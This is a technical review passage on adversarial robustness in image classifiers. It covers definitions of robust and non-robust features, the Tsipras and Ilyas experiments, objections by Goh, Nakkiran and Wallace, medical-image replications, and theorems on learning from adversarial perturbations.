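The strong input has the largest derivative, 49 times that of any weak input, so a saliency map would show one bright point among 10,000 dim ones. But the weak inputs together determine the prediction. A classifier without the strong input is 0.08 percentage points less accurate, while one without any of the weak inputs is about five points less accurate. Removing the inputs one at a time would not show this either, because no single weak input makes a noticeable difference.

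The shift of 0.06 is small beside the weak inputs' standard deviation of 1, but it makes them look exactly like inputs from the other class. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06, the correlation of $x_1$ with the label falls from 0.90 to 0.84, so $x_1$ is robust. The correlation of the rescaled sum goes from 0.95 to −0.95, so the sum is non-robust, even though it is the more useful feature of the two.

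An $\ell_2$ budget can reverse the classification of $x_1$ and the sum. To cancel the sum's correlation, the adversary has to move all 10,000 weak inputs by 0.03, a change of Euclidean length 3. Canceling $x_1$'s correlation takes a change of only 0.9. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the sum is therefore robust and $x_1$ is non-robust, although the data and features are the same. Each weak input is also non-robust on its own under this budget, because the adversary can flip any one of them but not all of them at once.

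### The cost of accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every accurate classifier for this dataset is vulnerable, however someone trains it. If its accuracy on ordinary inputs is at least $1 - \delta$ and the strong input is right with probability $p$, then an adversary who can shift each input by twice the weak inputs' mean can hold its accuracy to at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$, accuracy on attacked inputs is at most $19\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate on ordinary inputs. A classifier with 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore be right on at most 76% of attacked inputs, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can be right on at most 19%.

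This happens because some attacked inputs look the same as some ordinary ones. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 while the weak inputs look like those of class −1. On ordinary data, this almost always means that $x_1$ is wrong and the label is −1. Under attack, it usually means that $x_1$ is right and the adversary has shifted the weak inputs, so the label is 1. A classifier that has only the input to go on can't be right in both situations. To exceed 95% accuracy on ordinary data, it must predict the label that the weak inputs indicate, and then it misclassifies most attacked inputs.

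A second theorem covers the support vector machine, a linear classifier, when the weak inputs are slightly stronger. Standard training gives more than 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak inputs no weight, because a unit of weight on one raises the correct label's average score by that input's mean but lets the adversary lower the score by at least twice as much. Accuracy is then $p$ both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

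The same calculation suggests a rule of thumb that an input helps a linear model under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ only if the input's average product with the label exceeds $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The standard classifier had weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one had none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Attacks reduced accuracy on the training images from 98% to 14% for the standard classifier and from 94% to 76% for the adversarially trained one.

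They also ran standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker pixels, accuracy on ordinary images rose and robustness fell, as expected from the artificial example. They acknowledge that some of the weight on very weak pixels may reflect chance patterns in a limited training set, in which case those pixels would be useless on new images.

The theorem depends on a dataset for which no classifier is both very accurate and robust, so it doesn't show that accuracy and robustness conflict on photographs. People can recognise slightly altered photographs, which is some evidence that images are different. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training produces an accurate, non-robust one. Non-robust features can therefore make a model vulnerable even when a classifier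 could be robust without losing any accuracy.

### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyze a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. The inputs have mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Fitting this model to the data and choosing the likelier class gives a linear classifier:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sign}\left( x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu \right)$$

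The Mahalanobis distance uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ to measure a change relative to how much the inputs vary in that direction, so a change of a given size counts for more where they vary little. But the adversary's budget is in the $\ell_2$ norm, which treats all directions alike.

A classifier has two independent inputs. The first has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1. The classifier's weights, each mean divided by its variance, are 1 and 30. A typical input with $y = 1$ scores $1 + 9 = 10$. Lowering the first input by 0.5, or half a standard deviation, reduces the score to 9.5. Lowering the second by 0.5, or five standard deviations, reduces it to −5. Both changes are the same size, so the second input is non-robust under the adversary's budget, although by itself it predicts the label far better than the first.

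Theorem 1 in their paper measures this mismatch. Instead of a fixed budget, the adversary faces a penalty of strength $C$ on the size of the change. If $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the variances along the independent directions of the data, the increase in the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left[ \left( \frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i - 1} \right)^2 - 1 \right]$$

The formula requires every $C\sigma_i$ to exceed 1, since otherwise the adversary could raise the loss without limit. The printed theorem penalizes the length of the change, but its proof uses the change that is optimal for a penalty on the squared length. With $C = 2$ and two directions of variance 1, the sum is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, the sum is 36.4, and nearly all of it comes from the direction with less variance. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when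 all the variances are equal, so that the data's distance and the adversary's distance agree up to scale.

The loss here measures how improbable an input is under the fitted distribution for its class, not how often the classifier errs. The formula contains the variances but not the means, so a direction with little variance adds to the damage even if the two classes have the same mean along it and the classifier therefore ignores it. The theorem describes a non-robust feature only where the means also differ.

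Theorem 2 describes what changes when the model trains against the adversary. The learned means stay correct, but for small enough budgets the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the adversary's way of measuring distance, and $\lambda$ falls as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows. With no budget, $1/\lambda$ is zero and $\Sigma_r$ equals $\Sigma$. As the budget grows, the identity matrix makes up more of the blend. The proof slightly simplifies the problem by having the adversary use one linear rule for all inputs and meet the budget on average, a difference that vanishes as the number of inputs grows.

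In the example with two inputs, $\lambda = 100$ corresponds to a budget of about 0.06. The learned variance of the first input rises only from 1 to 1.02, while the second input's rises from 0.01 to 0.026. The second input's weight falls from 30 to about 11.5, and accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 99.92% to 99.83%. Since the input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, robust training also changes the gradient's direction. Ilyas and colleagues interpret robust training as imposing a prior, an assumption about which features the model should use.

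This model gives a precise example of what a non-robust feature could be, but it contains only two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier. Experiments are needed to determine whether photographs also have directions that vary little and still predict the label.

### Objections to the definition

Goh's other method of building a feature exposes a weakness in the definition. It mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that says nothing about the label, and the mixture can qualify as useful and non-robust. Take the strong input $x_1$ from the example of Tsipras and colleagues, and add a pixel $u$ that has mean zero, a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the label:

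$$f(x) = \frac{x_1 + 100u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The correlation of $f$ with the label is 0.64, all of it from $x_1$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06, the adversary can shift $100u$ by 6, which outweighs $x_1$ and lowers the worst-case average to −3.6. The definition thus puts $f$ in the same category as the sum of 10,000 weak inputs. But the distinction that matters most for the question of reliance is that an attack on the sum reverses real evidence about the label, while an attack on $f$ mostly exploits a pixel that the model would do better to ignore.

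Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but reply that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the whole explanation. They argue that an attack on a mixture changes only the useless part, and that a model could not learn to classify ordinary images from useless parts alone, but their model did learn to classify them. Goh agrees that the experiments separate the two kinds of feature, and finds this surprising because the definition does not. Goh leaves finding a definition that separates them as an open problem.

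A broader objection comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who calls the definition "vacuous". Nakkiran gives two reasons:

- Every data distribution has non-robust features under this definition, so finding them reveals nothing about the structure of the data.
- For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so the answer depends on which functions one is willing to consider.

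Let $f$ be any robust feature of MNIST digits, and let $f'$ be $f$ plus 1,000 times a corner pixel. The corner pixel is zero in every image, so $f$ and $f'$ are equal on every image and equally useful. But an adversary who can change the pixel by 0.1 can change $f'$ by 100. Even if no pixel is constant, we can get the same result by redefining $f$ at scattered points that the data hit with probability zero, because the definition allows any function.

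The objection is correct about the definition as written. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answers Nakkiran's experiments but not this objection. It comes closest elsewhere, in a clarification that a given model need not learn useful non-robust functions even if the data admit them, and that some architectures might be unable to. This changes the claim from one about which functions exist to one about which functions networks learn. That claim is substantial, but the definition alone no longer supports it.

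### Narrower definitions

One response is to limit which functions count as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in a network's penultimate layer, whose values are the inputs to the final linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues identify a network's learned features in the same way. This restriction excludes $f'$ unless the network computes it. It doesn't answer Goh's objection, since a single unit can still mix a useful part with a useless one. It also makes the features depend on the particular trained network as well as the data.

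Others have questioned the use of correlation. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses an alternative definition in which a feature is non-robust if a perturbation can make its distributions in the two classes nearly match. Suppose the class means are $2.1\varepsilon$ apart. If the adversary moves each class towards the other by $\varepsilon$, the means keep their order, so the feature would count as robust under a test based on means. But the two distributions may then overlap almost completely, making the feature nearly useless for telling the classes apart. Correlation can also miss information. A feature that is near 0 in one class and near 10 or −10 in the other, equally often, has no correlation with the label, although its absolute value separates the classes perfectly.

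Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, change both the measure and the set of functions. They call a feature useful if its sign predicts the label more accurately than always guessing the more common class, and non-robust if an adversary can reduce that accuracy to about zero. The sum of weak inputs is useful and non-robust by these definitions, because the shift of 0.06 reduces its accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%.

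They derive the set of functions from a kernel method, which predicts by comparing an input with every training image through a fixed similarity function. An extremely wide network trained in very small steps behaves like such a method. Each eigenvector of the table of similarities between training images supplies one feature, and the features add up to the network's prediction. The architecture and the training images determine the whole list of features, so nobody can add an arbitrary $f'$ to it.

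On cars and planes from CIFAR-10, some of these features were useful and robust, and others were useful but non-robust. The robust ones mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so such networks learn them first. The leading features were also similar across the seven architectures Tsilivis and Kempe compared, as one would expect if the features depend more on the data than on the particular network. They could also display each feature's share of an adversarial perturbation as an image. The networks people use in practice are narrower and trained with larger steps, so their similarity function changes during training, and they may learn different features.

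## Experiments that train on only robust or only non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues edited training images so that only certain features still matched the labels, because nobody can list the features of a practical image classifier and delete the non-robust ones. They trained new networks on the edited images and tested them on ordinary photographs. If a network trained on images in which only non-robust features match the labels can classify ordinary photographs, those features must also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

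They used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal.

### Copying features onto unrelated images

The robust dataset starts from a ResNet-50, a common residual network, that the team trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. They took its features to be the activations $g(x)$ of its penultimate layer. They wanted a new dataset in which those features are as useful as before and all others are useless:

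$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y f(x)] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[y f(x)] & \text{if the network uses } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To approximate this, they made one new image for each training photograph. For a photograph $x$ of a frog, the procedure is:

1. Pick another training photograph at random, whatever its class. Suppose it shows a truck.
2. Change the truck photograph's pixels by gradient descent so that its activations approach the frog's, which means minimizing $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ over the new image $x_r$. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
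3. Add the result to the new training set with the label "frog".

Gradient descent starts from a randomly chosen photograph so that the other features are useless for predicting the label. Any feature it leaves unchanged comes from that photograph, which has no connection with the label. This works only if matching the chosen activations leaves all other features unchanged. The team had to assume that it does, because they had no way to observe features that the network does not use.

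As a control, repeating the procedure with the activations of a standard network produced the non-robust dataset. Its images mostly still look like the starting photographs, so a person would see a truck labeled "frog", whereas the corresponding image in the robust dataset looks like a frog.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the resulting networks classified correctly, without an attack and under $\ell_2$ attacks of two sizes.

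| Training data and method | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a considerably robust network, even though the training included no adversarial attacks. The control shows that this robustness depends on which model supplies the activations copied onto the random images. The team also attacked the new network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the loss function of Carlini and Wagner, and its accuracy at the smaller budget levelled off at about 48%. Both datasets gave the same results with architectures other than the ResNet-50 used to produce them, so the images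 do not just encode that network's weights.

Ilyas and colleagues infer that adversarial vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a network trained on the robust dataset came out fairly robust, even though the optimizer, the residual architecture and the other ingredients of ordinary training were unchanged. They conclude that none of these ingredients makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data.

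The results give less support to the claim that the procedure removes the non-robust features. At the larger attack budget, the new network classified 21.9% of images correctly, compared with 70.9% for the adversarially trained network whose features it was supposed to inherit. Part of the shortfall comes from the unusual training images. At the smaller budget, the new network's accuracy was 77% on its training images, 62% on new images made in the same way and 48% on ordinary test images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got similar accuracy without an attack (84.5% for the robust dataset and 81.5% for the non-robust one). Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255, however, the accuracy of the network trained on the robust dataset fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

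In the control experiment, a network trained on apparently mislabelled pictures classified 87.7% of real photographs correctly. When the team started from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy with the non-robust dataset fell to 45.6%, perhaps because the resulting images were too unlike real ones. Accuracy with the robust dataset fell only slightly, to 84.1%.

### Adversarial examples with the wrong labels

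The copying procedure does not limit how much pixel values can change, so an image in the non-robust dataset might contain more than tiny traces of the frog. A second pair of datasets avoids this by keeping every change within a perturbation budget.

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a dog. They choose a target class $t$, here "cat", and use PGD to find the small change that makes a standard network most confident in it:

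$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L(x', t)$$

This attack lowers the loss for a target class, whereas the attack in earlier sections raises the loss for the correct class. A photograph of a dog altered toward the class "cat" still looks like a dog, but it is stored with the label "cat". Every training photograph is altered and relabelled with its target class in this way, and a new network is trained on the results by standard training. The network is then tested on unmodified photographs with their correct labels. Each training image is altered with 100 steps of PGD, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger images of Restricted ImageNet.

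There are two versions of this dataset, which differ in how the team chose the target:

- **Random-label dataset:** the target is a class drawn at random. The draw includes the photograph's own class, so before the attack the visible content has no correlation with the label.
- **Fixed-rule dataset:** the target is always the next class in the list, with the last class going to the first. In CIFAR-10, every cat gets the label "deer" and every dog gets the label "frog".

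| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-rule dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 classes are dogs. Unless the test set is balanced, a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%. Neither way of assigning labels trains a network to favour that answer, but CIFAR-10 is still the clearer test.

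The CIFAR-10 results extend to a second set of test photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers collected later, the random-label network scored 55% and the fixed-rule network 44%. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 62.0% and 33.4% on the original test set. Their fixed-rule result is ten points lower than in the original experiment but still far above chance.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that non-robust features alone are enough to classify real photographs reasonably well, and that networks learn them in standard training. The blank corner pixels of MNIST digits help to show why this result is informative. Suppose a network is sensitive to those pixels only because of leftover random weights. An attack towards the class "7" would then brighten some corner pixels, and a new network trained on the altered images could learn that bright corners mean "7".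 On real digits, where the corners are always blank, the new network would do no better than chance. Engstrom and colleagues make the same argument about any feature that has a large weight but doesn't generalize.

This also counts against the idea that adversarial examples are purely a product of overfitting, since patterns peculiar to the training images would not help classify new ones. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for any data distribution, the perturbations contain enough information about the classes for wide two-layer networks to generalize from them.

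### Why a fixed rule is the stricter test

In the random-label dataset, the attack can introduce a weak correlation between robust features and the labels. Engstrom and colleagues give an example with two classes and one robust feature $f$, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Because the labels are random, $f$ is uncorrelated with them before the attack. The attack can change $f$ by at most 0.1, so it raises $f$ by 0.1 on every image labeled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on every image labeled "dog". If $y$ is 1 for the label "cat" and −1 for "dog", the average of $y f$ rises from 0 to 0.1. A network could learn from this weak correlation that a higher $f$ means "cat", which is correct on real photographs. It would then do well on the test without using any non-robust feature.

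A fixed relabeling rule prevents this. With two classes, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog gets the label "cat". The attack lowers $f$ from 1 to 0.9 on the cats and raises it from −1 to −0.9 on the dogs, so the average of $y f$ is −0.9. The feature now predicts the training labels almost as well as before, but with the classes swapped, and a network that relied on it would get every real photograph wrong. Robust features can therefore only lower the test score. A network that scores well must have learned something else, even though the robust features also predicted the training labels.

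The team tested whether the fixed-rule network relied more on robust or non-robust features by scoring it against both the correct labels of the test photographs and the labels that the rule would assign. If the network classifies a photograph of a dog as "dog", it has used the non-robust features, and if it classifies it as "frog", it has used the robust ones. The team also built a fixed-rule dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change in response to such small changes to the image.

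| Network attacked to build the dataset | Matches correct label | Matches label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the standard network, the new network followed the non-robust features more than twice as often as the robust ones. When they came from the adversarially trained network, the new network mostly learned to match the visible content to the swapped labels. The second row shows that wrong labels and small perturbations alone aren't enough to produce the effect. The random-label version of this control scored 25.2% on the correct labels, well above chance, which suggests that random labels let some robust signal through.

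Engstrom and colleagues take the first row as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones in natural settings. The new network did prefer them, but PGD had pushed each of its training images as far towards the target class as the budget allowed, so the non-robust features may be stronger and more consistent than in ordinary photographs. A network trained on unmodified images might give them less weight. The experiment shows what the new network relied on, but it does not show how much the original network relied on the same features.

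Ilyas and colleagues do take that step, and they argue that methods that make saliency maps look cleaner, such as SmoothGrad, hide predictive features that the model uses. An explanation of a standard network could then not be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people, and fixing this would require training the network differently. This conclusion follows if many of a standard network's correct predictions depend on non-robust features, but if only a few do, a smoothed map might leave out little that matters.

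### Transfer between architectures

Non-robust features may also explain why perturbations transfer between separately trained networks. If the features are properties of the data, networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a feature for one network will also reverse it for the others.

Ilyas and colleagues predicted from this that some architectures would be better than others at learning a ResNet-50's non-robust features. Those architectures would score higher after training on the fixed-rule dataset, which contains a ResNet-50's features, and would be easier to fool with a ResNet-50's adversarial examples after training on ordinary data. The two measurements come from separately trained networks, so the procedure does not force them to agree.

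The team tested five architectures and found, as predicted, that the better an architecture did on real photographs after training on the fixed-rule dataset, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. The pattern also held when they counted an attack as successful only if the second network gave the intended wrong label. This stricter count, which Nakkiran suggested, is better evidence of a shared feature because a perturbation could cause miscellaneous errors just by disturbing the image.

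The experiment tested only five architectures, and all the perturbations came from one kind of network. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures because it processes images in a similar way, whether or not the shared features are useful on real photographs. Nakkiran, who was not on the team, built perturbations designed not to transfer, and new networks could learn almost nothing from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that this result fell on the same trend line.

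### Five kinds of medical image

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applied the random-label method to medicine in 2026, and also measured what happens to the different networks when image quality drops. It used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). The images measured 32 by 32 pixels. For each dataset the researchers trained three networks of the same architecture, a wide residual network, without any pretraining that might have brought in features from elsewhere:

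- **All features:** standard training on the original images.
- **Non-robust only:** standard training on adversarial examples. The researchers took every training image that the first network classified correctly, perturbed it towards a random class with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and gave it that class as its label.
- **Mainly robust:** a form of adversarial training called TRADES, with the same budget. Its loss adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on an image and on its perturbed copy.

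They searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for each network, so a poor score is unlikely to reflect careless tuning. All scores are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over classes so that common diagnoses do not dominate.

The non-robust-only networks did much better than chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. The mainly robust network scored only about two points higher on PneumoniaMNIST, at 83.68%, even though the non-robust-only network was trained on images that a radiologist would call mislabelled. The study had no fixed-rule version, so a small part of the non-robust-only scores may come from robust features.

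Networks with access to all features had the highest accuracy on every dataset. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the loss of useful non-robust features. But the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two datasets with the largest differences among those the study singles out.

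| Dataset and network | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, all features | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, mainly robust | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, all features | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, mainly robust | 72.60% | 60.90% |

OctMNIST has four classes, so the standard network was barely better than guessing on corrupted images, while the adversarially trained one lost about 12 points. Adversarial training helped by 8 to 33 points on all five datasets except PneumoniaMNIST. The non-robust-only networks generally declined as steeply as the standard ones. The researchers believe both declines come from reliance on non-robust features, and the similarity between them is the best evidence for this.

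Under a strong set of adversarial attacks, accuracy fell to roughly 0% for the standard and non-robust-only networks, while the adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74%. Doubling the perturbation limit to 8/255 throughout made the adversarially trained networks slightly less accurate on unmodified images. It had mixed effects on the non-robust-only networks, but their accuracy stayed well above chance.

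Adversarial training may also help with blur and noise because it exposes the network to altered images, a reason unrelated to which features the network uses. The standard networks never trained on corrupted images, and the researchers acknowledge that adding corruptions to the training data could shrink the gap. They also tested only artificial corruptions, and another hospital's scanner might change the images in other ways.

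In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks correctly classified 4% to 5% of unmodified ImageNet test images that standard networks got wrong, while the reverse was true of 8% to 12%.

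## Do adversarial perturbations carry real signal or exploit model errors?

A network can be very sensitive to a direction in its input without using that direction to classify real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore distinguish two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit directions that are unrelated to the label on real photographs, so these examples are bugs that better training might remove. In World 2, adversarial examples exploit directions that predict the label, and training a network for accuracy encourages it to rely on those directions.

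### A useless direction and a useful one

Suppose a model tells cats from dogs by adding two features to get a score, $s = r + n$, and predicts "cat" when the score is positive. The feature $r$ is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. An attacker can change $r$ by at most 0.2 and $n$ by at most 2. In World 1, $n$ is 0 on every real photograph. In World 2, $n$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs.

The derivative of the score with respect to $n$ is 1 in both worlds, and an attack flips the predicted label in both, so neither the gradient nor the attack shows which world the model is in. Training a new model on the attacked images with swapped labels can distinguish the two worlds. Every attacked cat is labeled "dog" (−1) and every attacked dog is labeled "cat" (1). Under the simple loss that Ilyas and colleagues use, one training step from zero weights gives each feature a weight proportional to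 its average product with the new label.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cat, $(r, n)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Attacked cat, $(r, n)$ | (0.8, −2) | (0.8, −1) |
| Original model's score for the attacked cat | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| New model's weights for $(r, n)$ | (−0.8, 2) | (−0.8, 1) |
| New model's score for a real cat | −0.8 | 0.2 |

In World 1, the new model learns that a high $n$ means "cat". But $n$ is 0 on real photographs, so the prediction depends only on $r$, which the model learned with the wrong sign from the swapped labels, and it gets every real photograph wrong. In World 2, $n$ outweighs $r$, and the new model gets every real photograph right. The actual network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. That score is hard to explain if the perturbations contain only useless directions.

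The World 2 model would still classify every photograph correctly without $n$, because $r$ is enough. So even this result doesn't show how much the original model relied on $n$.

### Robust cues in the random-label data

The argument fails if the new labels are random. The attacks then give robust features a weak but correct correlation with the labels, so even in World 1 the new model could classify every real photograph correctly from $r$ alone.

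Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10 using the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one per class. Because the features are linear, Goh could calculate that at least 80% of the classifier's test predictions stay the same under any change to the image with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.25. Goh then used only these features to train a linear classifier on each of the two mislabelled datasets. Accuracy on real test images was 23.5% for the classifier trained on the random-label data and 6.81% for the one trained on the fixed-rule data.

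Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the result of Ilyas and colleagues for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. The ten features account for about a quarter of that network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. This is a lower bound, since nonlinear robust features may leak too. However, Goh tested robustness at half the budget used to build the datasets, so some of the ten features might not count as robust at the full budget.

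Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and say it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-rule dataset. Goh found no leakage there, since the score was below chance, as expected when robust features point to the wrong class. Goh considers it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy. The case for World 2 therefore rests mainly on the fixed-rule result, which has the lower accuracy of the two.

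### Learning from other wrong labels

A network can also learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 for only two passes through CIFAR-10, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then relabelled the training images with this network's predictions and discarded the images it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

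In another experiment, Wallace used a classifier of handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Wallace considers all these results to be forms of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's predictions. The wrong labels come from a trained model and so contain information about it. To illustrate this, Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points in a plane and trained a small network until it had memorised them. A second network, trained only on the first one's adversarial examples, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would average 16. The labels were random, so there was no real feature to learn, and the second network had partly copied the boundary the first had memorised.

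Engstrom and colleagues reply that their experiment works across architectures, so the new network must be learning the same features, as they claim, rather than copying weights. They suggest that Wallace's half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels would learn the same association, which would help it recognize real frogs.

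The reply makes a convincing case that the first network learned useful features. Wallace tested the second network on the same 32 points that the first had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that neither network had seen, where copying a memorised boundary would not help. Distillation can explain how the information reaches the second network, but the first must have learned something that generalizes. Wallace's results do weaken the idea that learning from wrong labels is itself a sign of non-robust features, because the network may be using features that people can see, such as a green background.

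### Theorems for two-layer networks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how a perturbation can contain information about the classes. They considered two classes and a network with one hidden layer, trained indefinitely in infinitesimal steps. They also assumed that the training images $x_n$, treated as lists of numbers, are nearly at right angles to one another. By an earlier theorem, the network's prediction for an input $z$ is then the sign of

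$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n\, (x_n \cdot z)$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive and $y_n$ is the label, 1 or −1. The gradient of $F$ is $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, a weighted sum of all the training images, with those from one class added and those from the other subtracted. An $\ell_2$ attack on this boundary adds or subtracts a scaled copy of that sum, so every perturbation contains information about the whole training set.

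If a second network trains on the perturbed images with new labels $t_n$, its predictions follow the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\, t_n\, (x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \; + \; \varepsilon\, \frac{F(z)}{\left\| \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n \right\|}$$

The left-hand term comes from the wrongly labelled images. The right-hand term comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the original network's prediction. When the new labels are random, the contributions to the left-hand term mostly cancel. For a typical test image, the left-hand term then shrinks relative to the right-hand term as the number of training images grows, and the two networks agree. They can disagree on inputs that closely resemble a few training images.

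Kumano and colleagues also prove a version of their result in which the attacker adds the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. This rules out help from content already in the images, such as a horse in the background of a frog photograph labelled "horse".

The fixed rule is harder to analyze. With two classes and swapped labels, the two terms oppose each other and grow at about the same rate, so the formula doesn't show which is larger. Kumano and colleagues discuss this case only under the extra assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

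The first set of theorems requires training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another, which real images are not, and a perturbation budget that shrinks as the training set grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, by the same team, drops both conditions. Its theorems cover any data distribution and a standard one-step gradient attack of any size, but they require a very wide hidden layer. The width must grow with the square of the number of input values per image, so CIFAR-10 needs a width of about 9.4 million, before constant factors. The weights of such a wide network barely move during training, which makes it possible to calculate what the network learns.

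The perturbation is again roughly a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on images similar to the one under attack. The two networks agree on an input when the main part of each network's score is far enough from zero and the two main parts have the same sign. More input dimensions make the first condition easier to meet, while larger perturbations and more training images help only up to a point. In a simulation with 100 inputs, about 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the theorem requires.

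Practical image classifiers are much deeper and usually narrower. The team points out that its analysis covers only low-level features (the raw training images), whereas deep networks are thought to learn more abstract ones. The theorems also prove only that the second network agrees with the first, so if the first had memorised nonsense, the second would copy it, much as in Wallace's example with 32 points.

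Kumano and colleagues also say they do not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust. A sum that adds cat images and subtracts dog images could be a blurry difference between the average cat and the average dog, which might well be robust. The theorems therefore explain how perturbations can carry class information, but do not show that this information consists of non-robust features.

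### A geometric explanation

Two papers explain the mislabelled-data result without relying on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes it to interfering combinations of useful circuits inside the network. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) attributes it to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

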